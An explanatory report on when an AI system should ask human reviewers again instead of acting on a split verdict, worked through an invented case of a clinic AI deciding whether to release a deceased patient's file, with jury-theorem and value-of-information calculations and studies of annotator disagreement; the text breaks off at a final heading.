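# When an AI should ask humans again instead of acting on a split verdict

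## What is a split verdict, and what can an AI do with one?

A split verdict is a set of human rulings on the same case that do not all agree. One can arise when an AI system has to act and relies on people to tell it whether an action is permitted or right. Each person whose answer the AI seeks or relies on is a reviewer, and each answer is a ruling. When reviewers disagree, the AI must either act on the rulings it has or ask again. Asking again can prevent a serious mistake, but it takes people's time and may only produce the same disagreement.

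The rest of this report uses one invented case. An AI manages a medical clinic's records, and a woman asks it for the file of her late father, a former patient. The AI consults three reviewers. Two say to release the file and one says to refuse. Wrongly releasing the file can't be undone once the daughter has read it. If the AI wrongly withholds the file, it can still send it later, though it can't undo any harm caused by the delay.

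### The available moves

The AI has six moves.

1. Act on the majority: release the file, two votes to one.
2. Take the cautious default, which is the action an AI takes while no ruling settles the case, usually the one that is easiest to undo. Here that means withholding.
3. Re-query the same reviewers, by putting the case to the three of them again.
4. Re-query others, by putting the case to new reviewers of the same standing.
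5. Add context or discussion: find out something new about the request, or let the reviewers read each other's reasons, before they rule again.
6. Escalate: pass the case to someone with more authority or expertise, such as the clinic's lawyer.

In a neighbouring field, the labelling of text for language software, majority voting remained the dominant way to settle disagreements between annotators, according to a large analysis by Klie, Castilho and Gurevych cited in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026). *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that majority labels can obscure the views of minority groups and lead to biased models. A dataset's builders can at least keep every annotator's answer and revisit the label later, whereas the clinic can't revisit a release.

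A well-known example from Frank Jackson (1991), which reappears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, illustrates the case for the cautious default. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that A is not the best drug. The entry assigns +100 to a full cure, −100 to death and +90 to partial relief, so B and C each have an expected value of 0, while A has 90.

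Withholding the file, like drug A, avoids the worst outcome, at least if the worst outcome is a wrongful release. Drug A is also nearly as good as the best outcome, and whether the same is true of withholding depends on why the daughter wants the file. A week's delay does little harm if she is curious about her father's last years, but withholding carries a serious risk of its own if her surgeon needs to know by Friday which hereditary disease he had.

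Waiting can also settle a question that was meant to stay open. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) lists strategies that Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit described for people facing uncertain choices, and two of them look alike from outside. Someone who takes a small step makes a narrow, reversible decision now and leaves the larger question for later. Someone who adopts a presumption acts as if a claim were true until particular circumstances arise. A cautious default starts as a small step but becomes a presumption if nobody returns to the case, as when the daughter is told "not yet" for so long that it amounts to a refusal.

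Asking always takes time, and the AI has to do something in the meantime, so in practice it both withholds and asks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation this way: the agent suspends its work, the software routes the decision to a higher authority, and the agent resumes only when that authority responds. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can recover the most value by deferring to someone else before it commits to an action, and that value may shrink as side effects accumulate. For the clinic's file, nearly all of it is lost once the file is sent.

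### Three readings of a ruling

Whom the AI should ask, and for what, depends on what it takes a ruling to be. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) raises the same question about the annotators who compare chatbot answers, which developers use to train language models (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Coyne argues that developers rarely state what role the annotators' judgments play, although that role determines whom they should recruit and how they should combine their judgments. For the clinic, three readings matter: a ruling can be evidence about a right answer, an expression of the reviewer's own values, or a grant of permission. These overlap with Coyne's three models but don't match them exactly.

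On the first reading, a verdict is evidence. There is a right answer to whether the AI should release the file, and each reviewer is a somewhat reliable witness to it. A ruling counts because of its content, and it gives the AI a reason to *believe* something. The standard argument for consulting many witnesses is Condorcet's jury theorem, which states roughly that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain that the theorem needs voters who judge independently, are more likely to be right than wrong, and are voting on a matter that has an objective answer. They think real voters almost never meet the independence and competence conditions as the theorem states them, though weaker versions exist.

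Suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time whichever answer is correct, the reviewers judge independently, and both answers were equally likely at the start. A majority of three is then right about 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 92%. But the 78% is an average over unanimous and split panels. Once the AI learns that its own panel split two to one, a yes and a no cancel out, and the majority answer is 70% likely to be right, the same as after a single ruling. On the evidence reading, the AI therefore has a clear reason to ask again, because another independent ruling would change the odds. It has a much weaker reason to ask the same three people, because their second answers will depend heavily on their first.

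Suppose instead that the rulings express values. One reviewer cares most about a dead man's privacy and the other two about a daughter's wish to know, and none of them has made an error. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observes that common training methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one truth, when the conflict might be evidence of plural values that deserve a place in the system. If the rulings express values, gathering more of them is like running a larger poll. Three people are a tiny sample, and the AI may want to know whether two to one is typical of the clinic's staff or patients or an accident of who was on duty. Coyne makes the corresponding point about community standards, where the developer wants to estimate the spread of opinion itself, so a percentage is the right summary and a bare yes or no loses information. But if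 opinion in the clinic really divides 60 to 40, even a perfect survey will only report that split, and the AI will still need some rule about whose values count to reach a verdict.

Permission works differently from both. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of Betty, a clinician who must by law ask for a patient's consent before giving a certain anaesthetic. She expects the patient to refuse, and she must defer even if she is confident that the patient is choosing wrongly. The refusal may be poor evidence about medicine, but it settles the matter because it comes from the patient.

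If the clinic's rulings are permissions, then counting them may be the wrong test altogether. In *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, there are two ways to combine the authority of several people. Under an "all-of" rule the action needs everyone's authority, so each person has a veto; the example is a purchase that needs the requester, the manager and the finance budget. Under an "any-of" rule one qualified person is enough. The framework's default is all-of, on the grounds that an agent which silently assumes any-of will carry out actions that nobody has fully authorized. Apply this to the file. If the clinic uses all-of, the single refusal blocks the release. If it uses any-of, the first yes was sufficient and the AI had no need to consult the others. The two-to-one majority does no work in either case. (A clinic could of course adopt majority rule for its permissions, but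 somebody with the power to do so would have to adopt it.)

Permission for one step does not carry over to the next. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, so an AI that may open the father's file may still have no right to send it. An AI also can't treat its confidence that someone would agree as consent. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's beliefs about what people want separate from a ledger of what they have authorized, and only a verified act of consent, change of scope or revocation alters the ledger. An AI that is 95% sure the clinic's director would approve still doesn't have the director's approval. On the permission reading, the reason to ask again is that a required approval is missing or that the AI doesn't know who is entitled to give it, so another opinion from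 a colleague without that authority adds nothing, however wise the colleague is.

Coyne thinks the correct reading depends on the standard behind the question. If the standard holds regardless of anyone's opinion, as with the safe dose of a drug, judgments are evidence. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, treating judgments as evidence is a mistake. The developer should then look to authority or to a model Coyne calls extension, in which annotators predict what the system's designers would say. Judgments can also have more than one role. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which a jury's verdict binds people both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how the court selects them.

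The clinic's request probably contains all three kinds of question, and the AI should separate them. "Does the law allow us to release this?" is a question about evidence, "Would you want a file like this released?" is about values, and "Do you authorize the release?" is a request for permission. If the AI sent its three reviewers a vague "Is this OK?", they may have answered three different questions. Coyne suspects that vague instructions like this partly explain why annotators agree so little. Vague wording is only one of several possible causes of a split.

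### Normative uncertainty

If the AI has asked clearly and the reviewers still disagree, it may face normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and knows it will buy either a restaurant meal for herself or bed nets that protect eight children against malaria for two years. She doesn't know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more research on bed nets would not resolve that.

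The clinic's split could be of either kind. If the third reviewer refuses because she doubts that the caller is really the daughter, the uncertainty is factual and an identity check will deal with it. But suppose all three accept the same facts: the caller is the daughter, the father left no instructions, and the file contains a psychiatric history he never mentioned to his family. Two reviewers think her interest in knowing outweighs his privacy and one thinks it does not. That disagreement is about what is right. It need not be purely moral, either. Steingrüber and Baum point out that an AI has to respect law and social convention as well as morality, and that people may disagree about how these interact even when they agree about each one alone. (Their example of the domains coming apart is taking food from a supermarket's bin, which may be morally fine and illegal.)

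Other people's disagreement should make the AI less sure. Steingrüber and Baum treat uncertainty as the rational response when reasonable people judge the relevant reasons differently. MacAskill and colleagues explain that someone who has thought about a question as long as you have and disagrees with you may know arguments, or have had experiences, that would change your mind if you had them too. Or one of you may be biased or have made a mistake. You can't tell which of these explains the disagreement, so you should be less confident. They compare hard ethical questions to two people adding up a restaurant bill in their heads and getting different totals. Each should think it quite likely that the error is their own. If both had carefully checked the sum several times, they would have less reason to doubt themselves.

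The argument works only if the reviewers are roughly equals. If the lone refusal comes from someone who misread the request, the AI learns nothing about ethics from it. Steingrüber and Baum also describe a deeper doubt about whether a unique right answer exists. This doubt also affects the readings above, because treating rulings as evidence presupposes such an answer. An AI can therefore be unsure both what is right and whether further rulings could help it find out. Permission is again a separate question. The AI might be certain that release is right but have no authority to do it, or it might have a valid approval and still have doubts.

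### A split is different from an unclear request

Most research on when AI agents should ask questions concerns another problem, in which one user has made an unclear request. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, are typical. Their example is a user who tells an agent to book a flight to London and doesn't mention a budget, a departure time or whether a layover is acceptable. The user has preferences about these things and the agent can't see them. At each turn the agent either asks a question or commits to an action. Its score is

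U(θ, a) − c(H),

where θ is the user's hidden intent, a is the action the agent finally takes, U measures how well the two fit, and c(H) is the burden that the whole conversation H placed on the user. The agent asks only when it expects the answer to improve the action by more than the question costs.

That trade-off also applies to split verdicts, as does the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after hearing an answer instead of before, ignoring any drawbacks of asking. The hidden θ is harder to carry over. When a traveller says she won't accept a layover, that settles the question because it was about what she would accept. In the clinic, all three reviewers may have fully understood the request and answered it clearly, so a follow-up question could clarify the first reviewer's view without reducing the disagreement. Before it can calculate the value of another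 ruling, the AI has to decide whether to replace θ with a right answer, a spread of opinion, or the decision of whoever is entitled to make it.

Guidance for deployed systems has the same gap. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". When Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and their users want different things, Claude should weigh their wishes according to role. It should also be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about instructions to be more conservative. Applied to the clinic, that would favour the refusal. But ranking by role can't settle a split among three reviewers of the same rank. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one person, lists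 conflicts among several principals (the people an assistant acts for) as a direction for future work. It also mentions proposals that draw on social choice theory, the formal study of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

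## Why do reviewers disagree, and can an AI tell?

The clinic's two-to-one split could have several causes. A reviewer may have clicked the wrong button, or known something the others didn't. The disclosure rule may allow two readings. Or the reviewers may differ over how much a dead man's privacy matters. A step that resolves one kind of disagreement can do nothing for another. These causes roughly follow a classification by Sandri and colleagues (2023), which *Beyond Consensus* summarizes as sloppy annotation, missing information, ambiguity and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the dominant cause in the offensive-language data they studied.

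*Beyond Consensus* also separates random from systematic variation. Random variation has no stable pattern, as when a tired reviewer answers carelessly. Systematic variation comes from something that persists, such as a reviewer's moral outlook or a badly worded question. More independent rulings can average out random variation but not systematic variation.

### Slips and missing facts

A slip is the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with. The AI should ask all three reviewers to confirm their answers, so that anyone who misread the request or clicked the wrong button can correct the mistake. Escalating to the clinic's lawyer would waste her time. If the AI asked only the dissenter, it would miss a slip by one of the two who said yes, and correcting that slip would reverse the majority.

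*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to separate mistakes from real disagreements. Annotators labelled how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether their own labels and explanations still held up. A label counted as an error only if the annotators who chose it rejected all their own explanations for it. In the usual method, annotators discuss their labels until they agree, and every abandoned label counts as an error, even if the person who chose it merely gave in. The self-check avoids this, although a reviewer can endorse the same mistake twice.

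Some slips are systematic. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Asking these raters again with the same instructions would probably produce the same mistake, so the AI would have to reword the question.

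If a fact is missing, such as whether the caller is really the daughter, the AI should find it out and tell every reviewer. Until then, new reviewers would only add their own guesses.

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing fact. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. One psychiatrist explained that the same reply might help one patient and harm another, so rating it meant imagining the patient, and each rater might imagine a different one. There was no real patient to ask about. The clinic, by contrast, can ask the daughter why she wants the file.

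### Unclear rules

Reviewers can agree on every fact and still read a rule differently. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) describes a case close to the clinic's. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies must release records on request unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers internal material that officials wrote before a decision as part of deliberating over it. Two attorneys with expertise in this law independently reviewed 447 paragraphs from the files of Elena Kagan, a White House lawyer in the 1990s and later a Supreme Court justice.

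The two attorneys disagreed on 75 paragraphs, about 17%. In 69 of the 75, the second attorney thought the exemption applied and the first did not. When they met to compare their answers, they found that a substantial number of the disputed paragraphs came from "talking points" and similar notes for officials about to speak in public. The law on these was unsettled. In one 2018 ruling, a federal court reasoned that an employee who drafts talking points needs to know that her advice will stay private. In another ruling the same year, the court objected that this reasoning would put many important public statements beyond the reach of the Act.

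After consultation, the attorneys agreed on all 75 disputed paragraphs. The first attorney changed 60 answers and the second changed 15, and 62 of the paragraphs ended up as exempt. The consultation gave Baron and colleagues the consistent labels they wanted for training software, but it couldn't settle the law, so a different pair of attorneys might have agreed on the opposite reading. The task was also simpler than a real review, because the attorneys ignored the legal test of whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

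If the clinic's rule is unclear, the AI should take it to someone who can interpret or change it. Polling more reviewers would show which reading is more popular, which is a poor guide to what the law requires. The reviewers could make their later rulings more consistent by agreeing on a reading, but that reading could still be wrong.

### Differing values

If the reviewers disagree because they hold different values, new facts or a second round of questions are unlikely to bring them to agreement, and a larger poll would not settle whose values count.

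The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues may be an example. They trained together on the scoring guide for 90 minutes, yet their agreement was poor on all eight qualities they rated. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Rater A also tended to score higher than Rater C, with higher scores in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in only 15%.

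The raters agreed least about whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, Rater C explained that a high score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a disagreement about values, which better training or measurement would not remove.

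I'd be less sure of that conclusion than they are.

The scoring guide left room for both readings. It described a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as including a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply with no disclaimer that also doesn't overstep fits neither description, so some of the gap may come from an unclear rule. The evidence from C's harm scores is also doubtful. The paper takes C's high scores to mean that C saw the replies as more harmful, but in the printed guide a 5 means "No foreseeable harm". Because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from slips.

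### What people disagree about when they compare chatbot answers

The largest of these studies, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examined ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Its two datasets contain paired responses to the same prompt. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four annotators said which response in each pair they preferred and whether the preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

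A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Zhang and colleagues then sorted the causes into ten categories. The percentages for these categories add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

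| Category | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
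| Safety | How to handle a safety concern | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or claim to be unable | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

These are mostly judgments of an answer's quality, not of whether an action is permitted, so the high figure for verbosity doesn't explain why people disagree about releasing a medical file. The categories about safety and refusal come closest to permission, but their frequency varied a great deal between the datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They based this on examining the examples, however, and a sensible reason for disagreeing may not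 be the reason an annotator had.

They also tested whether scores from reward models, which predict how people would rate a response and guide a chatbot's training, reflect disagreement among people. Mostly, the scores did not. For one model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, the two responses' scores differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most called it a tie. The gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs, and 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. A language model acting as judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, almost the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which people agreed.

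Standard reward models were slightly worse than chance at identifying pairs that people would disagree about. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of scores did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So if the clinic's AI consulted only one person, or nobody, a decisive score from a model like these would be weak evidence that other reviewers would agree.

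### Diagnosing a split

When reviewers split, the AI can ask each of them how confident they are, what their reasons are, what facts they assumed and what rule they applied. Suppose the third reviewer writes, "Refuse, because she's entitled to the file." The reason contradicts the ruling, so this looks like a slip. If she writes that she assumed nobody had checked the caller's identity, a fact is missing. If she and a colleague cite the same policy but disagree about whether it covers dead patients, the rule is unclear. If all three give the same facts and read the rule the same way but still disagree, the most likely explanation is a difference in values.

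A reviewer's confidence is harder to interpret. A hesitant reviewer may lack a fact or find the case close, and a confident one may have misread the request. The AI can learn more by asking reviewers what would change their answers. If the third reviewer would say yes once someone had confirmed the caller's identity, the AI knows what to find out. If nothing about the caller would change her mind, more facts about the caller are unlikely to help.

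But people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may make up a justification afterwards, according to psychological research cited by Oesterling and colleagues. They instead infer each annotator's rule from past labels. Their software lists what a text contains, such as a mention of a weapon, and then finds a simple rule that reproduces the annotator's answers. For five AI annotators, these rules predicted the label correctly 71% to 83% of the time. The researchers also edited texts to remove whatever, according to the rule, had triggered an "unsafe" label. In most cases, the annotator's new label matched the rule's prediction.

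At the clinic, a record of past rulings might show that the third reviewer refuses whenever a file contains psychiatric notes. That would suggest her disagreement is systematic and less likely to be a slip. But the method needs many earlier rulings on similar cases, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it shows what annotators disagree about but not why. The reviewer might refuse because of her values, or because she thinks the law requires it. The AI shouldn't guess her reason from her age or background, since *Beyond Consensus* warns that group identity doesn't uniformly predict how an individual will judge.

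Even people who study disagreement agree only moderately on its causes. Three of the researchers behind *Diverging Preferences* independently assigned causes to 50 new examples from each of two datasets. Their agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. These researchers had developed the categories or worked closely with them, so an AI that reads three short explanations from busy clinic staff shouldn't expect to do much better.

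The causes of disagreement are hard to tell apart partly because they overlap. *Beyond Consensus* points out that people with different identities can read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways, and that an apparent difference in perspective may include confusion and fatigue. Oesterling and colleagues find unclear rules and differing values especially hard to separate. Their example is an instruction that an AI should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but nobody can make it precise without deciding whose understanding of those values should count.

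The AI may be wrong about why the reviewers disagree, so it should start with easy checks that could correct it. It can ask the reviewers to confirm their answers and give them all the same facts. If they still disagree, the main remaining explanations are an unclear rule and a difference in values. The AI may not need to know which it is yet, because in either case it can next ask the clinic's lawyer whether an existing rule settles the case. If none does, someone with the authority to make a rule has to choose.

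## How much is one more ruling worth?

Suppose the AI has ruled out slips, everyone has the same facts, and the reviewers still disagree. Whether to ask someone else then depends on whether another answer could change what the AI does. The value of information measures this as the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best action now.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the value of information with Jonny, who has fifty ice-cream cones to sell at a profit of $1 each. A stall by the beach costs $10 for the day. He will sell every cone if it is sunny and none if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. With no forecast he should take the stall, because his expected profit is 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15. With a perfect forecast he would take it only on a sunny day, and his expected profit would be 0.5 × $40 = $20. The perfect forecast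 is therefore worth $5 to him, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth $2.50. All of this value comes from rainy days when the forecast keeps him at home, so a forecast would be worth nothing if he would take the stall regardless.

As a formula, the value of information is

VOI = Σ_y P(y) × max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)]

where y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, and E[U(a)] is the expected value of action a. E[U(a) | y] is the same quantity once the AI has heard answer y, and "max_a" means that the AI picks the best action available. The AI should ask if VOI is greater than c, the cost of asking in the same units. If there are several possible questions, the agent that Dong and colleagues describe asks the one with the highest VOI − c, and acts if none is positive.

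### The clinic calculation

To apply the formula to the father's file, we assume that release was equally likely to be right or wrong at the start. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and the reviewers judge independently. A correct release scores +10, a wrong one scores −50, and withholding scores 0, which ignores any harm from delay.

If p is the probability that release is right, releasing the file has an expected value of 10p − 50(1 − p). That value is positive only if p is above 50/60, or about 0.83. After a 2–1 vote for release, p is 0.8, because the no cancels one yes, leaving a single yes. Releasing is worth 8 − 10 = −2, so the AI should withhold the file even though the majority favours release.

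Suppose the AI can ask a fourth reviewer. The chance that release is right and she approves it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that release is wrong and she approves it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If she approves, p rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, and the AI releases the file. If she refuses, p falls to 0.5 and the AI withholds it, as it would have done without asking. Her ruling is therefore worth 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 50 = 4.4. Knowing the right answer for certain would be worth 8.

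A fourth ruling is worth nothing after a 3–0 vote for release, because the AI is already 98% sure and a refusal would only lower that to 94%, which is still enough to release. It is also worth nothing after a 1–2 vote, because an approval would only raise p from 0.2 to 0.5, which is too low to release. With these payoffs and reviewers, one more ruling has value only if p is between about 0.56 and 0.95, and its value peaks at 5.0 at the break-even point.

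Several rulings can have value together even when the next one alone has none. After a 1–2 vote, the AI would release the file if the next three reviewers all approved, and those three rulings together are worth about 0.7. After a 3–0 vote, two refusals in a row would stop the release, and the pair is worth about 0.1. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it would miss both gains. The gains are small here, and three questions take more of the reviewers' time than one.

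An answer can also matter without changing p, for example by giving the AI a permission it lacks. Tang and colleagues point out that a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. They add that asking can also have a social effect. The father's doctor might appreciate being consulted even if her answer couldn't change the outcome.

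If the AI has many open cases and one free reviewer, it also has to compare the value of a ruling across cases. This is easy here because the calculation is risk-neutral, meaning that a point counts the same wherever the AI gains or loses it. It is harder for a risk-averse clinic. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two standard measures, the rise in expected utility that information brings and the most a decision-maker should pay for it. Across different decisions, the two are certain to rank sources of information in the same order only if the decision-maker is risk-neutral. In one example, two departments are equally risk-averse about money, but over a range of risk tolerances one measure is higher for informing the first department and the other is higher for informing the second. The paper advises against using the rise in expected utility for such comparisons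 when attitudes to risk matter.

### What a two-to-one vote reveals

The cancelling of a yes against a no follows from a formula that List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives from Condorcet's model of a jury. If r is the probability that release is right before anyone votes, s is each reviewer's reliability, and m is the number of approvals minus the number of refusals, then

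p = r·s^m / (r·s^m + (1 − r)(1 − s)^m)

If all voters are equally reliable, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin of the vote, not on the size of the panel. List compares a 12–0 vote with a vote of 507 to 493. The near-tie is the stronger evidence, because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

List concludes that a group trying to find the truth should require a fixed margin rather than a fixed proportion before it acts. In the clinic example, votes of 2–1 and 6–3 are both two-thirds majorities, but with reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the first gives p = 0.80 and the second gives p = 0.98. With the payoffs above and even starting odds, the AI should release the file whenever approvals lead by at least two.

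The starting probability matters too. If only one in five requests for a dead patient's file deserves approval, a 2–1 vote to approve leaves a 50% chance that approval is right. A third approval would raise that to 80%, still below the break-even point, so the fourth ruling is worth nothing.

Reliability is harder to estimate than the starting odds. List shows that the margin alone no longer determines the probability that release is right if reviewers make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose reviewers lean towards approving, and are right 90% of the time when release is right but only 70% of the time when it is wrong. A refusal is then stronger evidence than an approval, and a 2–1 vote for release gives a probability of only 0.56 that release is right. If they lean equally far towards refusing, the same vote gives 0.94.

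The AI may also not know how reliable its reviewers are. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat every possible level of reliability as equally likely at first, then use the vote to update that estimate. The size of the panel then matters as well as the margin, because disagreement is a sign that the voters are unreliable. A vote of 507 to 493, for example, suggests they are barely better than coin tosses. For the clinic, suppose all the reviewers share one reliability, which is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. The probability that approval is correct is 0.75 after a lone approval, but only 0.69 after a 2–1 vote to approve.

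The table applies the same payoffs and even starting odds to a 2–1 vote for release under each assumption.

| What the AI assumes about its reviewers | Probability that release is right | Best action now | Value of one more ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct | 0.80 | Withhold | 4.4 |
| Right 90% of the time when release is right, 70% when it is wrong | 0.56 | Withhold | 0 |
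| Right 70% of the time when release is right, 90% when it is wrong | 0.94 | Release | 0 |
| Share an unknown reliability between 50% and 100% | 0.69 | Withhold | 0 |

In the first three rows, the reviewers are right 80% of the time on average, yet the AI should ask again in only one of them. In the last row, the AI would gain nothing from a fourth ruling after a split but would gain a little, 0.25, after a unanimous vote for release, because a refusal would then make it doubt the other three. So the figure of 4.4 depends on knowing a lot about the reviewers. If the clinic has records of which past rulings turned out to be right, checking them may help the AI more than a fourth opinion.

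### Reviewers who share their mistakes

The calculation also assumed that the fourth reviewer would judge the case for herself. Suppose instead that, with probability 0.5, she approves regardless of the merits. She might see that two colleagues approved and follow them, or she might approve the request without examining it (rubber-stamping).

She now approves 90% of the time if release is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. Her approval raises p only from 0.80 to 0.86, and the value of asking her is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 1.2. If she approves automatically with probability q, her ruling is worth 4.4 − 6.4q, which falls to 0 when q is about 0.69. So if q is 0.7, the AI should not ask her. Her refusals are still as informative as anyone's, since she refuses only after examining the case, but they have no value here because the AI is already withholding the file.

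After a 2–1 vote for release, a fourth reviewer would approve whether she copies the majority or rubber-stamps every request. After a 1–2 vote, a copier would refuse and a rubber-stamper would still approve, because only the copier's answer depends on what her colleagues said. That dependence breaks the independence that Condorcet's theorem needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes models of dependent voting, including one in which each of the other voters copies an "opinion leader" with some probability.

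The AI could prevent copying by hiding earlier rulings from each new reviewer, but that wouldn't make the rulings independent. According to the encyclopedia entry, votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because voters share evidence, assumptions and working conditions. If one reviewer is wrong, it's more likely that something misled her, and the same thing may have misled the others.

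A theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, which the entry presents, takes account of this. They assume that circumstances sometimes mislead voters but more often help them. Accuracy then still rises with group size, but it approaches a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling is the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

This ceiling could stop the clinic's AI from ever releasing the file. Suppose all the reviewers read the same summary of the case, written by the AI, and one summary in five is misleading. A reviewer is right 80% of the time with a sound summary and 20% of the time with a misleading one. Three unanimous approvals make the AI 79% sure that release is right, and more approvals can never raise that above 80%, because the summary may have misled everyone. The break-even point is 0.83, so further rulings on the same summary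 are worth nothing. The AI should instead check the summary, or give the original file to a reviewer who hasn't read the summary.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for numerical estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly. The simplest case shows how strong the effect is. If n estimates are equally precise and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

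n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Yes-or-no rulings don't follow this formula exactly, but it gives the AI the same reason to prefer a fourth reviewer with different training or different information to one who works beside the first three.

### If there is no right answer

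So far, we have assumed that release is right or wrong regardless of what the reviewers think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the right answer can depend on a standard that a society has constructed for itself, rather than a universal moral truth, as long as the standard existed before the vote. For example, if the clinic already had a policy on dead patients' files, reviewers could be better or worse at applying it, and the calculation would still work.

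In the earlier case, there is no such standard and the clinic's staff divide 60 to 40 in favour of release, so more rulings can only measure that division. A random sample of 100 people from a large staff would estimate the share in favour to within about ten percentage points 95% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would estimate it to within about three points equally often. The survey would not change how often two people picked at random disagree, which is 48% of the time.

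The survey could still be useful if the clinic had tied the decision to staff opinion, for instance by agreeing to release a file whenever most of its staff would. The AI would then need to know which side was larger, and three rulings are a poor guide to that. If the staff are equally likely to be 60–40 in favour of release or 60–40 against it, a 2–1 vote for release makes it only 60% likely that most of them favour it.

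An AI that mistook opinions for evidence would become far too confident. Suppose 60 reviewers approve release and 40 refuse. If the AI assumes that each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time, the margin of 20 gives odds of about a trillion to one that release is right. The AI should doubt that assumption, because such reviewers would produce about 20 dissenters out of 100 and almost never 40. With only three reviewers, the AI couldn't detect the mistake this way, because a 2–1 split is common whether they are providing independent evidence or expressing opinions.

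### The value of moral information

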